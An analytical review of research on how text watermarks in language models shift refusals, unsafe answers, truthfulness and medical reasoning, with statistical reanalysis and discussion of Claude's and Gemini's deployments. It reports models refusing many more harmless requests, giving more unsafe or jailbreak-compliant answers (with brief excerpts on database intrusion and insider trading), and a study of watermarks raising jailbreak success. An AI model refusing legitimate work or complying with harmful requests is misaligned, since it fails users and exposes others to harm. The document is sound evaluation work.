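The Gumbel watermark has no setting like δ, so the experiments varied the temperature instead. Both watermarks reduced the reward slightly at low temperatures and appreciably above 0.6. This trend is weak evidence about the cause, because at a low temperature the most likely token is chosen almost every time, whatever the sampler does, so nearly any fault in a watermark would do less harm there.

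### Opposite shifts in different models

The results for refusals and safety differ from model to model:

| Model | Needless refusals, KGW | Needless refusals, Gumbel | Unsafe answers, KGW | Unsafe answers, Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +14.2% | +43.5% | Fewer | Fewer |
| Qwen2 7B | −7.0% | −9.1% | +1.2% | +3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Almost no change | Almost no change | More | More |
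| Mistral 7B | Almost no change | Almost no change | More | More |

Phi-3-Mini already refused many harmless requests without a watermark, and the watermark made it refuse more of them. Verma and colleagues therefore count the change as guard amplification, even though the model's safety scores improved. The other three models show guard attenuation. In some models, KGW added about 200 unsafe responses in the economic harm category and about 75 in the malware category.

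The paper does not specify whether the percentages in the table are percentage points or relative changes. If Phi-3-Mini refused 100 of the 680 harmless requests without a watermark, relative increases of 14.2 and 43.5 percent would add about 14 and 44 refusals, or 2.1 and 6.4 percentage points. Increases of 14.2 and 43.5 percentage points would add about 97 and 296 refusals.

The changes are more likely to be in percentage points. An appendix puts the "baseline" for Phi-3-Mini's needless refusals at about 100 and refers to the chart of changes in refusals. "Baseline" there seems to mean a single watermarked response rather than the best of several, and 14.2 percent of 680 is 97, which is close to the appendix's figure. On the same reading, Qwen2 refused 48 fewer harmless requests and gave 46 more unsafe answers under KGW. Under the Gumbel watermark, it refused 62 fewer harmless requests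 and gave 149 more unsafe answers.

### How much could be chance

A refusal rate measured on 680 independent responses has a standard error of at most

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 680) = 1.9 percentage points

The difference between two such rates has a standard error of at most 2.7 points, so chance would rarely produce a difference above about 5.3 points. All four changes in needless refusals for Phi-3-Mini and Qwen2 are larger than that. Phi-3-Mini's rise under the Gumbel watermark is 16 times the standard error.

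The true margin is probably smaller, because both versions of a model answered the same requests. A request that the model always refuses or never refuses adds no noise to the comparison. If four in five requests were like this and the model had a 50% chance of refusing each of the others, the standard error of the difference would be 1.2 points.

With 3,819 safety prompts, the standard error of a difference is at most 1.1 points. Qwen2's 3.9-point increase in unsafe answers is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but its 1.2-point increase under KGW may be. On the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a difference of less than about 5 points in a single model could also be chance, though a fall in all four models is less likely to be.

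The results for individual categories of harm need more caution. Fourteen categories, four models and two watermarks give 112 changes, and five or six of them would pass a conventional significance test even if the watermarks had no effect.

All these calculations assume that the responses are independent, which is true of ordinary sampling but not of a watermark that reuses random numbers across requests. The standard errors rule out ordinary sampling luck as the cause of the larger shifts, but those shifts could still be due to the chance choice of key.

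### Larger models

Verma and colleagues repeated the experiments on three larger models. Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 27B gave more unsafe answers under both watermarks, while Qwen2.5 14B became overcautious under KGW. Mistral Small also became much less truthful, but the other two models' truthfulness scores changed little. KGW's harmful effects were concentrated in a few categories, particularly malware and economic harm, whereas the Gumbel watermark's effects were spread more evenly.

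They also compared Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. As the models grew, KGW added fewer unsafe answers and the Gumbel watermark added more. The larger models refused fewer harmless requests with either watermark, but they gave many more unsafe answers only with the Gumbel watermark. Both watermarks lowered truthfulness at every size, and KGW again lowered it more.

The evidence does not establish that larger models are more vulnerable to the Gumbel watermark. The 7-billion-parameter model is described as the largest in the discussion of this trend, so the trend may not cover the 14-billion-parameter one. The separate test of Qwen2.5 14B found almost no loss of truthfulness. It also contradicts the trend in refusals, because the model became more cautious under KGW.

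The tests on the four model sizes are also not independent, because the models share a tokenizer and a chat format. A single key would give all four the same random numbers in the same contexts, so a chance effect of that key could recur across sizes and look like an effect of scale.

### Altered trajectories

Verma and colleagues attribute these effects of a distortion-free watermark to its constrained randomness, which alters the trajectory of a response. Early choices affect everything that follows, and under a fixed Gumbel key they can all differ from those in an ordinary run. But this does not explain an average loss.

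Suppose a reply can open in one of two ways. The model chooses opening A 60 percent of the time and then goes on to answer truthfully with probability 90 percent. It chooses opening B 40 percent of the time and then answers truthfully with probability 30 percent. Overall, it is truthful in

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66 percent

of its replies. With fresh keyed numbers at each step, the Gumbel watermark picks A under 60 percent of keys, and under nine-tenths of those it continues truthfully. It picks B under the other 40 percent, and three-tenths of those lead to a true answer. The average over keys is again 66 percent.

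Each key confines a reply to one trajectory, meaning one sequence of tokens. Each seed of an ordinary random number generator does the same, and nobody expects an ordinary seed to make a model less truthful. The proof for complete responses already covers trajectories, because it shows that the watermark preserves the probability of every sequence when averaged over keys.

The explanation can work only where a condition of the proof fails. This happens, for example, when a context window recurs within a response, because the sampler then reuses its random numbers. The paper's description of the Gumbel sampler doesn't mention masking repeated windows, so this may have affected some responses. It would mostly affect long or repetitive ones, and it is unlikely to explain why a model refused 296 more harmless requests.

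### One key and a shared opening

A fixed key can affect refusals much more if every reply begins from the same window, because it then makes the usual opening words of a refusal more likely, or less likely, in every reply.

The two patterns that Verma and colleagues describe look very much like the effects of a watermark key that favours or disfavours refusals. If the key favours them, the model refuses more requests, both harmful and harmless, so its safety scores improve but it becomes less helpful. This matches the guard amplification seen in Phi-3-Mini. If the key disfavours refusals, the model refuses fewer requests of both kinds, as Qwen2 did.

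If KGW simply favored unlikely tokens, then averaged over keys it should make both harmful answers and needless refusals more common in a model that usually decides correctly when to refuse. Neither Phi-3-Mini nor Qwen2 behaved this way, and in Llama and Mistral only harmful answers increased.

A shared opening could produce a shift as large as 43.5 points, though only with an unusual key. Suppose Phi-3-Mini's chances of refusing the harmless requests were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and the first token alone determined whether it refused. Under the standard Gumbel watermark, about 13 percent of keys would then shift its refusal rate by at least 43.5 points, half of them upward. Harmless requests written to look dangerous may well include many that a cautious model would refuse only some of the time.

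The same account explains why Llama and Mistral hardly changed on harmless requests. They seldom refused these requests even without a watermark, and a watermark key has little effect on a decision that is already nearly certain.

Two results count against the explanation that these effects are accidents of the key. First, both watermarks moved Phi-3-Mini toward refusal and Qwen2 away from it, although KGW and the Gumbel watermark use a key in different ways. By chance, the two watermarks would agree in direction on both models one time in four. That is not rare, but it suggests that something about the models themselves may contribute. The stronger evidence is that truthfulness fell in all four models. Their vocabularies differ, so a key's chance effects should be roughly independent across models and should raise truthfulness about as often as they lower it. The probability that all four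 would fall by chance is therefore about one in 16.

### Which Gumbel sampler produced the results

Verma and colleagues added a second random draw to the Gumbel watermark to get varied candidates for best-of-n selection. This change makes the watermark biased. If they also used the modified version for the single-response runs, the alignment losses in those runs would not contradict any proof about the standard version.

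The paper does not identify the sampler in those runs, but several details point to the modified version:

- The list of contributions states that the modified method "was evaluated across several models" alongside KGW, and names the same four models.
- An appendix cites the table of detection results as evidence that the modified sampler remains detectable, yet the table calls it simply "Gumbel". The plain name can therefore mean the modified version.
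- The software for the best-of-n experiments supports "both KGW and our modified Gumbel scheme", with no mention of the standard one.

A table on variety of wording offers a further clue. It gives the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a collection of text divided by the total number of words. Choosing the better of two Gumbel responses requires the modified sampler, since the standard one would produce two identical responses. If the single responses came from the standard sampler, the ratio should jump between single and selected responses for the Gumbel watermark but not for KGW, whose sampler stayed the same. In relative terms, the ratio changed as follows:

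| Model | Change under KGW | Change under Gumbel |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.0% | +3.4% |
| Phi-3-Mini | −3.7% | −5.7% |

There is no such jump. On each model, the two watermarks changed in the same direction and by similar amounts, as if neither had switched samplers. The ratio also depends on text length, so this is suggestive at best.

Other evidence suggests that the experiments did not use the modified sampler. The discussion of the main results describes the Gumbel watermark as designed to be distortion-free, and a chart in the scaling analysis labels it distortion-free. The sizes of the losses are also hard to reconcile with the modified sampler. Suppose one token has a probability of 90 percent and a thousand others share the remaining 10 percent equally. On average over keys, the second draw would reduce the likely token's probability to about 59 percent, while KGW with δ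 = 2 and γ = 0.25 would reduce it to about 82 percent. The modified sampler should therefore have reduced truthfulness more than KGW did, but the measured loss for the Gumbel watermark was smaller than KGW's in every model.

For refusals, the modified sampler remains a plausible cause, even though by the paper's calculation it shifts a choice between two tokens by at most about 8 percentage points, far less than 43.5. A cautious model might stop and refuse at many points in a reply, so small increases in the chance of refusal can add up. If the chance at each of ten points rose from 1 to 3.7 percent, the chance that a reply contains a refusal would rise from about 10 to 31 percent.

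The paper's wording suggests that its experiments used the modified sampler, but the small losses of truthfulness suggest the standard one. Different experiments may have used different versions. Until it is clear which version each experiment used, the results cannot count as evidence against distortion-free watermarks.

### Differences in the software

The two sets of runs may also differ in more than the watermark. Many open models come with default settings such as top-p, which removes unlikely tokens before each draw. If the ordinary runs used these defaults while the watermarking code sampled from the full vocabulary, the watermarked text would contain more unlikely tokens and would probably be less truthful, even if the watermark were perfect.

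Verma and colleagues state that they sampled from the raw distribution, which is evidence against this. They generated the watermarked text for the larger models with vLLM-Watermark, a library that adds watermarking to a standard program for running language models. They do not report running that code with ordinary random numbers in place of the watermark's.

A run with fresh Gumbel noise at every token would be an excellent control, because it is just another way to sample from the model and should reproduce the original model's rates up to chance. Any larger difference would mean a fault in the software. If the rates matched, the next step would be to restore the keyed noise and repeat the benchmarks with many different keys, which would average out the accidents of individual keys but leave any bias in the sampler.

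Testing twenty keys on all three benchmarks would require 106,320 responses per model and watermark, which is manageable for models of this size. Twenty keys might still be too few to detect a small bias. If refusal rates varied between keys with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average over twenty keys would have a standard error of 4.5 points. With a hundred keys, the standard error would fall to 2 points.

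### What the judge counts as unsafe

So far the discussion has taken the verdicts of GPT-4o-Mini at face value. Let h be the true rate of unsafe answers, s the share of unsafe answers that the judge recognises, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

s × h + f × (1 − h)

If the judge flags the same share of unsafe answers (s) and the same share of safe answers (f) as unsafe with and without the watermark, its errors make a real difference look smaller. With s = 90 percent and f = 2 percent, a true increase of 10 points would appear as 8.8. The errors can create a difference where none exists only if they depend on the watermark. Suppose 10 percent of answers are unsafe with or without the watermark, but the watermark makes the wording of safe answers odd enough to raise f from 2 to 5 percent. The measured rate of unsafe answers would then rise from 10.8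 to 13.5 percent, although the true rate had not changed. This increase of 2.7 points lies between the two that Verma and colleagues measured for Qwen2.

Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Watermarking under Jailbreaking*, found that watermarks could raise the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. It rose most under biased schemes that alter the logits. They tested six watermarks on four language models, using two jailbreak benchmarks and three attack settings (Static, AutoDAN and DSN).

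But the responses often gave no more help with the harmful request. Han and colleagues showed this with human judgments and with StrongREJECT, which scores responses on whether they are specific and useful enough to serve the attacker's purpose. They conclude that a success rate from a judge alone can be sensitive to small changes in a model's word choice and may overstate how far the model complies.

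A model under attack may produce text that is neither a clear refusal nor a working answer, and a judge who must choose between two labels may well call it a successful attack. A biased watermark could make such responses more common because it pushes the model toward less likely words.

In some of the examples that Verma and colleagues publish, a watermarked model complies in tone, but the printed excerpts would be of little use to a criminal. The examples come from Llama 3.1 8B with the KGW watermark, and each appears next to the same model's reply without a watermark. When asked for a tutorial on breaking into a government database, the watermarked model introduces a tutorial on network penetration and describes each section as covering five layers, but the excerpt contains no instructions. When asked how to get a credit card in a dog's name, it advises obtaining a valid identification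 number for the dog. The model without a watermark handled both requests better.

In a more worrying example, the watermarked model is asked how to commit insider trading without being caught. It proposes a thought experiment and begins a list of steps, starting with how to gather information. A reply like this may well reflect greater compliance, which is consistent with Han and colleagues' finding, since they report a mismatch in many cases but not all.

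Their results are relevant to the earlier safety scores because those scores come largely from similar prompts. Two collections of attack prompts, SAP200 and ALERT Adversarial, supply 2,100 of the 3,819 prompts (55 percent). GPT-4o-Mini was also instructed to judge whether a response falls into a category of harm, not whether it would help anyone cause that harm. Part of the measured increase in unsafe answers from Llama, Mistral and Qwen2 may therefore be an increase in answers that merely look unsafe.

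Errors of this kind probably do not explain the Phi-3-Mini result. Refusals are much easier to recognise than harmful answers, so a judge is unlikely to have mislabelled 296 responses as refusals.

The reward scores raise a similar concern. Verma and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on ordinary text can fairly score watermarked text because both have the same basic linguistic structure. Jailbreak judges also evaluate ordinary language, yet watermarks shifted their verdicts without a matching change in compliance, so this assumption needs testing. Human graders could compare pairs of watermarked and unwatermarked responses that the reward model scored equally. For the safety results, scoring the existing responses again with StrongREJECT would show how much of the increase remains.

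## Measured effects on medical reasoning and in deployed systems

A watermark can damage a model's reasoning even when it leaves the final answers intact. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026) tested for this in medicine, where one wrong word can change a diagnosis, using five watermarks on 11 language models and 7 vision-language models. Accuracy mostly held, but under biased watermarks many more of the correct answers were reached through faulty reasoning.

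### Right answers with flawed reasoning

The text questions came from MedQA, a set of 2,000 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. Another 2,000 questions, from MedXpertQA-MM, came with images such as scans and biopsies. The models had to explain their reasoning before choosing an answer. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checked each explanation for invented drugs and diseases, misused terms, contradictions and other defects, without being shown which responses had a watermark. A physician checked 650 responses and agreed with the judge substantially on invented terms (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) but only moderately on misused ones (0.42).

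Rieff and colleagues wanted to compare the schemes at settings that detect 99 percent of watermarked responses with 1 percent false positives, but no distortion-free setting reached that target. They therefore used biased versions of SynthID-Text, with more than two candidates per match, and of the Gumbel watermark, with extra weight on the keyed noise. KGW and PPL are already biased. PPL favours tokens with high keyed scores but limits how improbable the text may become on average. They ran DiPmark only in its distortion-free form, so its detection rate was much lower.

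The table shows the results for Phi-4-14B, one of the two most affected models on the text questions.

| Watermark | Distortion-free | Detected | Accuracy | Correct answer, flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 81.4% | 11.4% |
| DiPmark | Yes | 60% | 80.5% | 15.0% |
| Gumbel, biased version | No | About 98% | 78.9% | 17.9% |
| KGW | No | 99% | 80.7% | 20.9% |
| PPL | No | Over 99% | 72.8% | 21.0% |
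| SynthID-Text, five candidates | No | 99% | 78.2% | 26.3% |

The rise from 11.4 to 26.3 percent therefore comes from a biased form of SynthID-Text, while the version Google described for Gemini has two candidates per match. With five candidates, a single round raises a token's probability from 10 to about 15 percent, averaged over keys, and Rieff and colleagues ran 30 rounds. Many of the errors they collected from watermarked responses look like they came from picking an unlikely token. One response mentions "plutonium channels" instead of potassium channels, and another invents an antibiotic called Naftifloxacin.

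Results at weaker settings support this explanation. Without a watermark, about 12 percent of Phi-4's correct answers contained a confident error, meaning fluent reasoning from a false premise. Under SynthID-Text, the rate was about 13.7 percent with two or three candidates, an increase that could be due to chance, but it rose to 19.1 percent with four candidates and 25.0 percent with five. Under KGW, it rose steadily with δ, from 14.2 to 21.6 percent.

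Rieff and colleagues also measured the accuracy of six language models with the distortion-free settings of DiPmark, SynthID-Text and the Gumbel watermark. Accuracy was higher than without a watermark in nine of the 18 results and lower in the other nine. The average change was −1.3 percentage points for DiPmark, −0.2 for the Gumbel watermark and +0.2 for SynthID-Text.

The exception is Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy fell by 5.6 points under DiPmark and 4.3 under the Gumbel watermark. Chance would rarely produce a fall of more than about 2.8 points. But in the paper's audit of reasoning, the same model lost only 1.6 points under DiPmark. The paper also gives three different figures, from about 17 to 39.5 points, for how much the medical model UltraMedical-70B lost under PPL. These discrepancies leave the exact size of the large effects uncertain, though their direction is clear.

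PPL also shows that accuracy can fall even when perplexity is unchanged. At its weakest setting, PPL keeps the average log-probability of the chosen tokens the same as in ordinary sampling, but UltraMedical-70B's accuracy still fell from 86.6 to 80.2 percent.

### A distortion-free watermark at a fixed key

DiPmark did the least damage of the five schemes, but Phi-4's rate of correct answers with flawed reasoning still rose by a statistically significant 3.6 points. Rieff and colleagues point out that the guarantee is an average over keys and assumes that the random numbers never repeat. Their result is evidence that the model did not behave neutrally under the one fixed key they used, which does not contradict the proof.

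The rate rose in all seven text models audited this way, by 1.0 to 3.6 points. If each model's rate were independently as likely to rise as to fall, all seven would rise one time in 128. However, four of the seven are built on Llama 3 and share its vocabulary, so a chance effect of the particular watermark key could affect all four. On the image questions, the rate rose in three models and fell in four.

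Repeating the audit with twenty keys would show whether the rise was an accident. If it persisted, repeated context windows would be a likely cause, because the responses are typically 250 to 450 words long and repeatedly name the same drugs and diseases, and the paper's description of the schemes does not mention masking. The software leaves the first four tokens of each response unwatermarked, so a shared first window cannot be responsible, but responses that begin with the same stock phrase can still share later windows.

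When the watermarked and unwatermarked responses both chose the correct answer, up to 40 percent of the pairs made incompatible claims about the diagnosis. This figure is alarming, but it has no control. Rieff and colleagues did not compare pairs of unwatermarked responses, which would also disagree sometimes. On MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, the share was 35 percent under unbiased DiPmark and 36 percent under biased SynthID-Text, which suggests much of the disagreement is ordinary variation between samples.

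A smaller experiment did vary the key. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-32B three image questions and began its responses with a helpful or misleading sentence. On a question about a boy with kidney disease after an infection, a misleading description of his biopsy lowered accuracy from 64.0 to 60.7 percent without a watermark. With PPL, accuracy after the same description was 43.5 percent. On another question, KGW lowered accuracy after a misleading sentence from 30.7 to 14.5 percent at δ = 1 and to 6.1 percent at δ = 3.

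Each result comes from 200 trials with varying keys, so one unlucky key cannot explain it. The watermark affected the model at the point where it accepted or dismissed the misleading clue. A biased watermark might do similar harm when a model decides whether to go along with a jailbreak. A distortion-free watermark with fresh random numbers should show no loss in these trials, since its proof covers this average over keys. Including one would have been a good test of the theory.

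### Marking only the final answer

Reasoning models write a long trace, usually hidden from the user, before they answer. Rieff and colleagues tested four such models, comparing a watermark on the whole output with one on only the final answer. They used KGW, so these results are also for a biased watermark.

With δ = 5, watermarking the full response made it 36 to 69 percent longer. The reasoning traces repeated themselves and rechecked facts the model had already established. Qwen 3.5 27B's accuracy fell from 94.6 to 77.1 percent, but was 94.1 percent when only the final answer was marked. For the smallest model, the judge found a risk of harm to patients in 63.7 percent of fully marked responses and 55.7 percent of responses with only the answer marked.

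Leaving the trace unmarked made detection somewhat weaker. At δ = 5, the detector caught 98.9 to 99.7 percent of final answers when both the trace and the answer were marked, and 92.4 to 98.8 percent when only the answer was. At δ = 3, the loss was larger for some models, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, where detection fell from 82.3 to 59.2 percent.

This method could also protect refusals. If a model samples its reasoning trace without a watermark, the trace has exactly its original distribution under every key. The key then cannot affect any decision made in the trace, such as whether to comply with a dangerous request. The watermark could still affect decisions made in the answer, and the method would not help a model that answers without a trace.

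### Quality scores for unbiased watermarks

The 2025 benchmark of unbiased watermarks by Wu and colleagues covers more distortion-free schemes, but its quality measures are coarser. It tests translation and summaries of news articles, and it scores the summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. The detection rates come from separate texts of about 500 tokens, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

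| Watermark | ROUGE-1 | Perplexity | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.381 | 6.39 | |
| SynthID-Text | 0.378 | 6.37 | 97.3% |
| MCmark, 10 lists | 0.376 | 6.39 | 97.1% |
| γ-reweight | 0.375 | 6.49 | 75.9% |
| Inverse transform | 0.375 | 6.58 | 48.3% |
| KGW, δ = 2 (biased) | 0.362 | 8.37 | 96.6% |

When each article was summarized once, all the unbiased schemes stayed close to the original model. SynthID-Text and MCmark also matched KGW's detection rate. In the medical tests, distortion-free SynthID-Text detected only 23 percent of one model's responses but 95 percent of another's. The watermark signal is weaker when a model is sure of its wording, so a provider that needs 99 percent detection on every kind of text would be tempted to use a biased version.

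One unbiased scheme, Kuditipudi and colleagues' inverse-transform method, scored only 17.99 BLEU on translation, about as low as KGW and more than two points below the original model. Its single-token proof rules out an average loss when the random numbers are fresh, so the cause could be a faulty implementation, an unlucky key or the reuse of numbers from its stored list. The benchmark does not separate these possibilities.

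ROUGE and BLEU would miss most of the medical errors. Replacing "potassium" with "plutonium" in a long summary changes only one word, so it barely affects the score.

### The live test on Gemini

Google tested SynthID-Text on Gemini users before adopting it. According to Dathathri and colleagues, the company sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. They analysed nearly 20 million responses and compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01 percent higher with the watermark, and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02 percent lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

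The watermarked model used the non-distortionary version of the watermark, which Google then adopted. Google DeepMind says this version covers text from the Gemini app and web experience.

The test is strong evidence that the watermark did not make ordinary answers noticeably worse. But both rates are shares of all thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test's precision depends on the number of ratings, which the paper does not give. If users rated 1 percent of the 20 million responses and 70 percent of those ratings were positive, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.4 percentage points.

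Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also a poor measure of safety. A user who wants instructions for a crime might well click thumbs-up if the model provides them and might click thumbs-down if it properly refuses. Users may also rate a fluent falsehood well, since they often do not know the answer to their own question.

In a smaller study, human raters compared Gemma 7B's watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. They found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Correctness is close to truthfulness, so this study bears more directly on alignment than the live test does, but ordinary questions provide little evidence about refusals.

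### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic wrote on 14 August 2026 that Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. The company reported that in internal testing the watermark had not affected the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but it gave no figures or sample sizes. It cited Google's live test and rater study as outside evidence, both of which used Google's models.

The most important detail Anthropic omits is which variant of the watermark it uses. It says that the watermark changes only the source of randomness, which fits a tournament with two candidates per match but not three or more. This suggests that Claude uses the distortion-free version, but the company does not say so outright or give the number of candidates. It also has not published the context length, the number of keys or the rules for masking repeated windows. Anthropic says that its watermarks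 apply to all text from supported models, but it is unclear whether that includes hidden reasoning.

Anthropic also says the watermark would not be applied after "2 + 2 =", where the model has little room for choice, but this statement is ambiguous. It may mean that every key gives the same answer when the model is certain, or that the software switches the watermark off below some level of entropy. Both would be compatible with a distortion-free watermark, as long as any rule for switching it off did not depend on the random numbers for that token.

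The account contains no measurements of refusals, jailbreaks or truthfulness with and without the watermark. The first word of a reply to a borderline request can have several candidates with similar probabilities, and the tournament can't distinguish that choice from the low-stakes ones the account describes, such as "overcast" or "grey". Anthropic could partly fill this gap by stating whether its regular safety evaluations ran with the watermark on and under the deployed key.

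Which models carry the watermark is better documented. As of early December 2026, they range from Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and include recent versions of Sonnet and Haiku. Output through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services is also watermarked. Anthropic warns that text from six older models may not reliably carry the watermark when a developer changes the temperature or similar settings. A safety test of those models at unusual settings may therefore reveal little about the watermarked product.

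The watermark detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, and some companies can use it to check their own Claude output. The detector can confirm that a text carries the watermark, but a test of neutrality requires comparison with the same model without the watermark, which the detector does not provide.

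### What critics get right

The strongest objection to the claim of no quality loss is that the evidence comes from tests of single responses. Keyvan (2026) points out in *AI text watermarking and quality loss* that these tests miss the loss of variety when people press "retry", a loss acknowledged in the supplement to the *Nature* paper.

Keyvan's most serious example concerns truthfulness. Some users ask a question several times and treat matching answers as a sign of confidence. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong date 40 percent of the time. Five independent responses would all contain it about 1 percent of the time. If the watermark key fixed the answer, all five would contain it for 40 percent of keys. The model would be just as truthful on average, but repeating a question would no longer be a useful check on its answers.

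This objection is consistent with the proofs, because their guarantee covers only single responses. How much it matters for Claude depends on the undisclosed variant and masking rules. The experimental support that Keyvan cites is slight. Natzir Turrado, a consultant, asked a watermarked open model for a travel story five times, and four of the stories opened almost identically.

John Gruber argues in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* that thumbs ratings are too blunt, because nobody gives a thumbs-down to an answer that says "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been slightly better. That is a fair criticism of the live test.

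Gruber also argues that a watermark must make text worse because it sometimes moves probability away from the model's best word. This would be right if the model otherwise always chose its most likely word, but ordinary sampling also passes over that word part of the time, and a distortion-free watermark does so equally often, averaged over keys. The argument does apply to biased schemes, such as the green and red lists Gruber uses to explain the technique, but Claude's version of SynthID-Text does not use those lists.

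### An outside audit of Claude

Desyatirikov directly tested Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.1 carries a watermark by checking whether someone without the key could find statistical traces of it. The audit used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not yet marked in September 2026, as controls. It did not test Anthropic's claims about quality or measure safety.

In the first ten versions of the test, Fable had to copy a number and then choose a word, and its choices showed no preference that depended on the number. Desyatirikov showed on an open model that such a test can miss a working watermark. If the system counts windows in the prompt as already used, it turns the watermark off exactly where the test would measure it.

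In the redesigned test, Fable had to assemble the number itself, and its choice of fruit depended strongly on the number's last digit. With nearly 5,000 usable responses, the main statistical test rejected chance (p = 0.0005). The audit's official result was still "inconclusive" because Desyatirikov had decided in advance not to count a result if refusals clustered on certain numbers, and refusals ranged from 78 to 177 depending on the last digit. A second way of estimating the noise also gave a weaker result (p = 0.055).

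The case became stronger in November, when the newly marked Sonnet 5 and two newer models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, showed patterns similar to Fable's. None of the three refused any requests. Desyatirikov now considers a watermark with shared keys the most plausible explanation, though it does not explain Haiku 4.5.

Even if the watermark caused these shifts, they would not show that it is biased. Under a fixed key, a distortion-free watermark should favour different fruits after different numbers. To detect bias, an auditor would need to average over many contexts and compare the result with the unmarked model.

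Outsiders cannot make that comparison for most Claude models, because Anthropic offers no way to turn the watermark off. Older models were available without the watermark at first, so anyone who saved Sonnet 5's answers to a safety benchmark during that time could repeat the benchmark now and compare. However, Anthropic might have changed other parts of the service in the meantime.

### How many responses a safety test needs

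The fruit test looked for shifts of around 50 percentage points in a choice that was meant to be finely balanced. A change in how often a model gives harmful answers could be hundreds of times smaller and still matter. Suppose a test collects n independent responses with the watermark and n without it, and both models give harmful answers at a rate close to p. The 95 percent margin of error on the difference is

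1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

For a rate of 1 percent and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, n is about 76,000. The table gives the number for each of the two models.

| Harmful-response rate | Margin of error | Responses per model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 point | 6,900 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 3,000 |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 76,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 points | 768,000 |

These numbers are for estimating a difference. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 1 to 1.1 percent, a test would need about 163,000 responses per model. Verma and colleagues used 3,819 safety prompts, which would give a margin of error of about 0.45 percentage points if 1 percent of answers were harmful. A test of that size could easily miss a watermark that made harmful answers a third more common.

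An imperfect judge raises the number of responses needed. If it flags 90 percent of harmful answers and 2 percent of safe ones, most of the answers it flags are safe. Estimating the true difference to within 0.1 points then takes about 278,000 responses per model, even if the judge makes the same errors with and without the watermark.

New prompts are more useful than repeated ones. Twenty runs of those 3,819 prompts would produce about 76,000 responses. But if the key fixes the response to each prompt, the watermarked model gives only 3,819 different results, and the margin can be as wide as 0.3 points instead of 0.1.

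An operator who wants to know whether the deployed model is safe can test only the deployed key. Testing whether a watermark is neutral on average requires several keys, because collecting more responses under one key does not remove that key's own effect. If the harmful-response rate varies between keys with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, reaching a margin of 0.1 points takes at least 16 keys, however many responses the test collects under each.

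A large provider could run such a test on its own traffic. Google's live experiment had about 10 million responses per model. If a reliable automatic judge had scored them for harm and found 1 percent harmful, the margin of error would have been below 0.01 percentage points. Even if only one response in 10,000 had been harmful, the experiment could have measured that rate to within about a tenth of its value.
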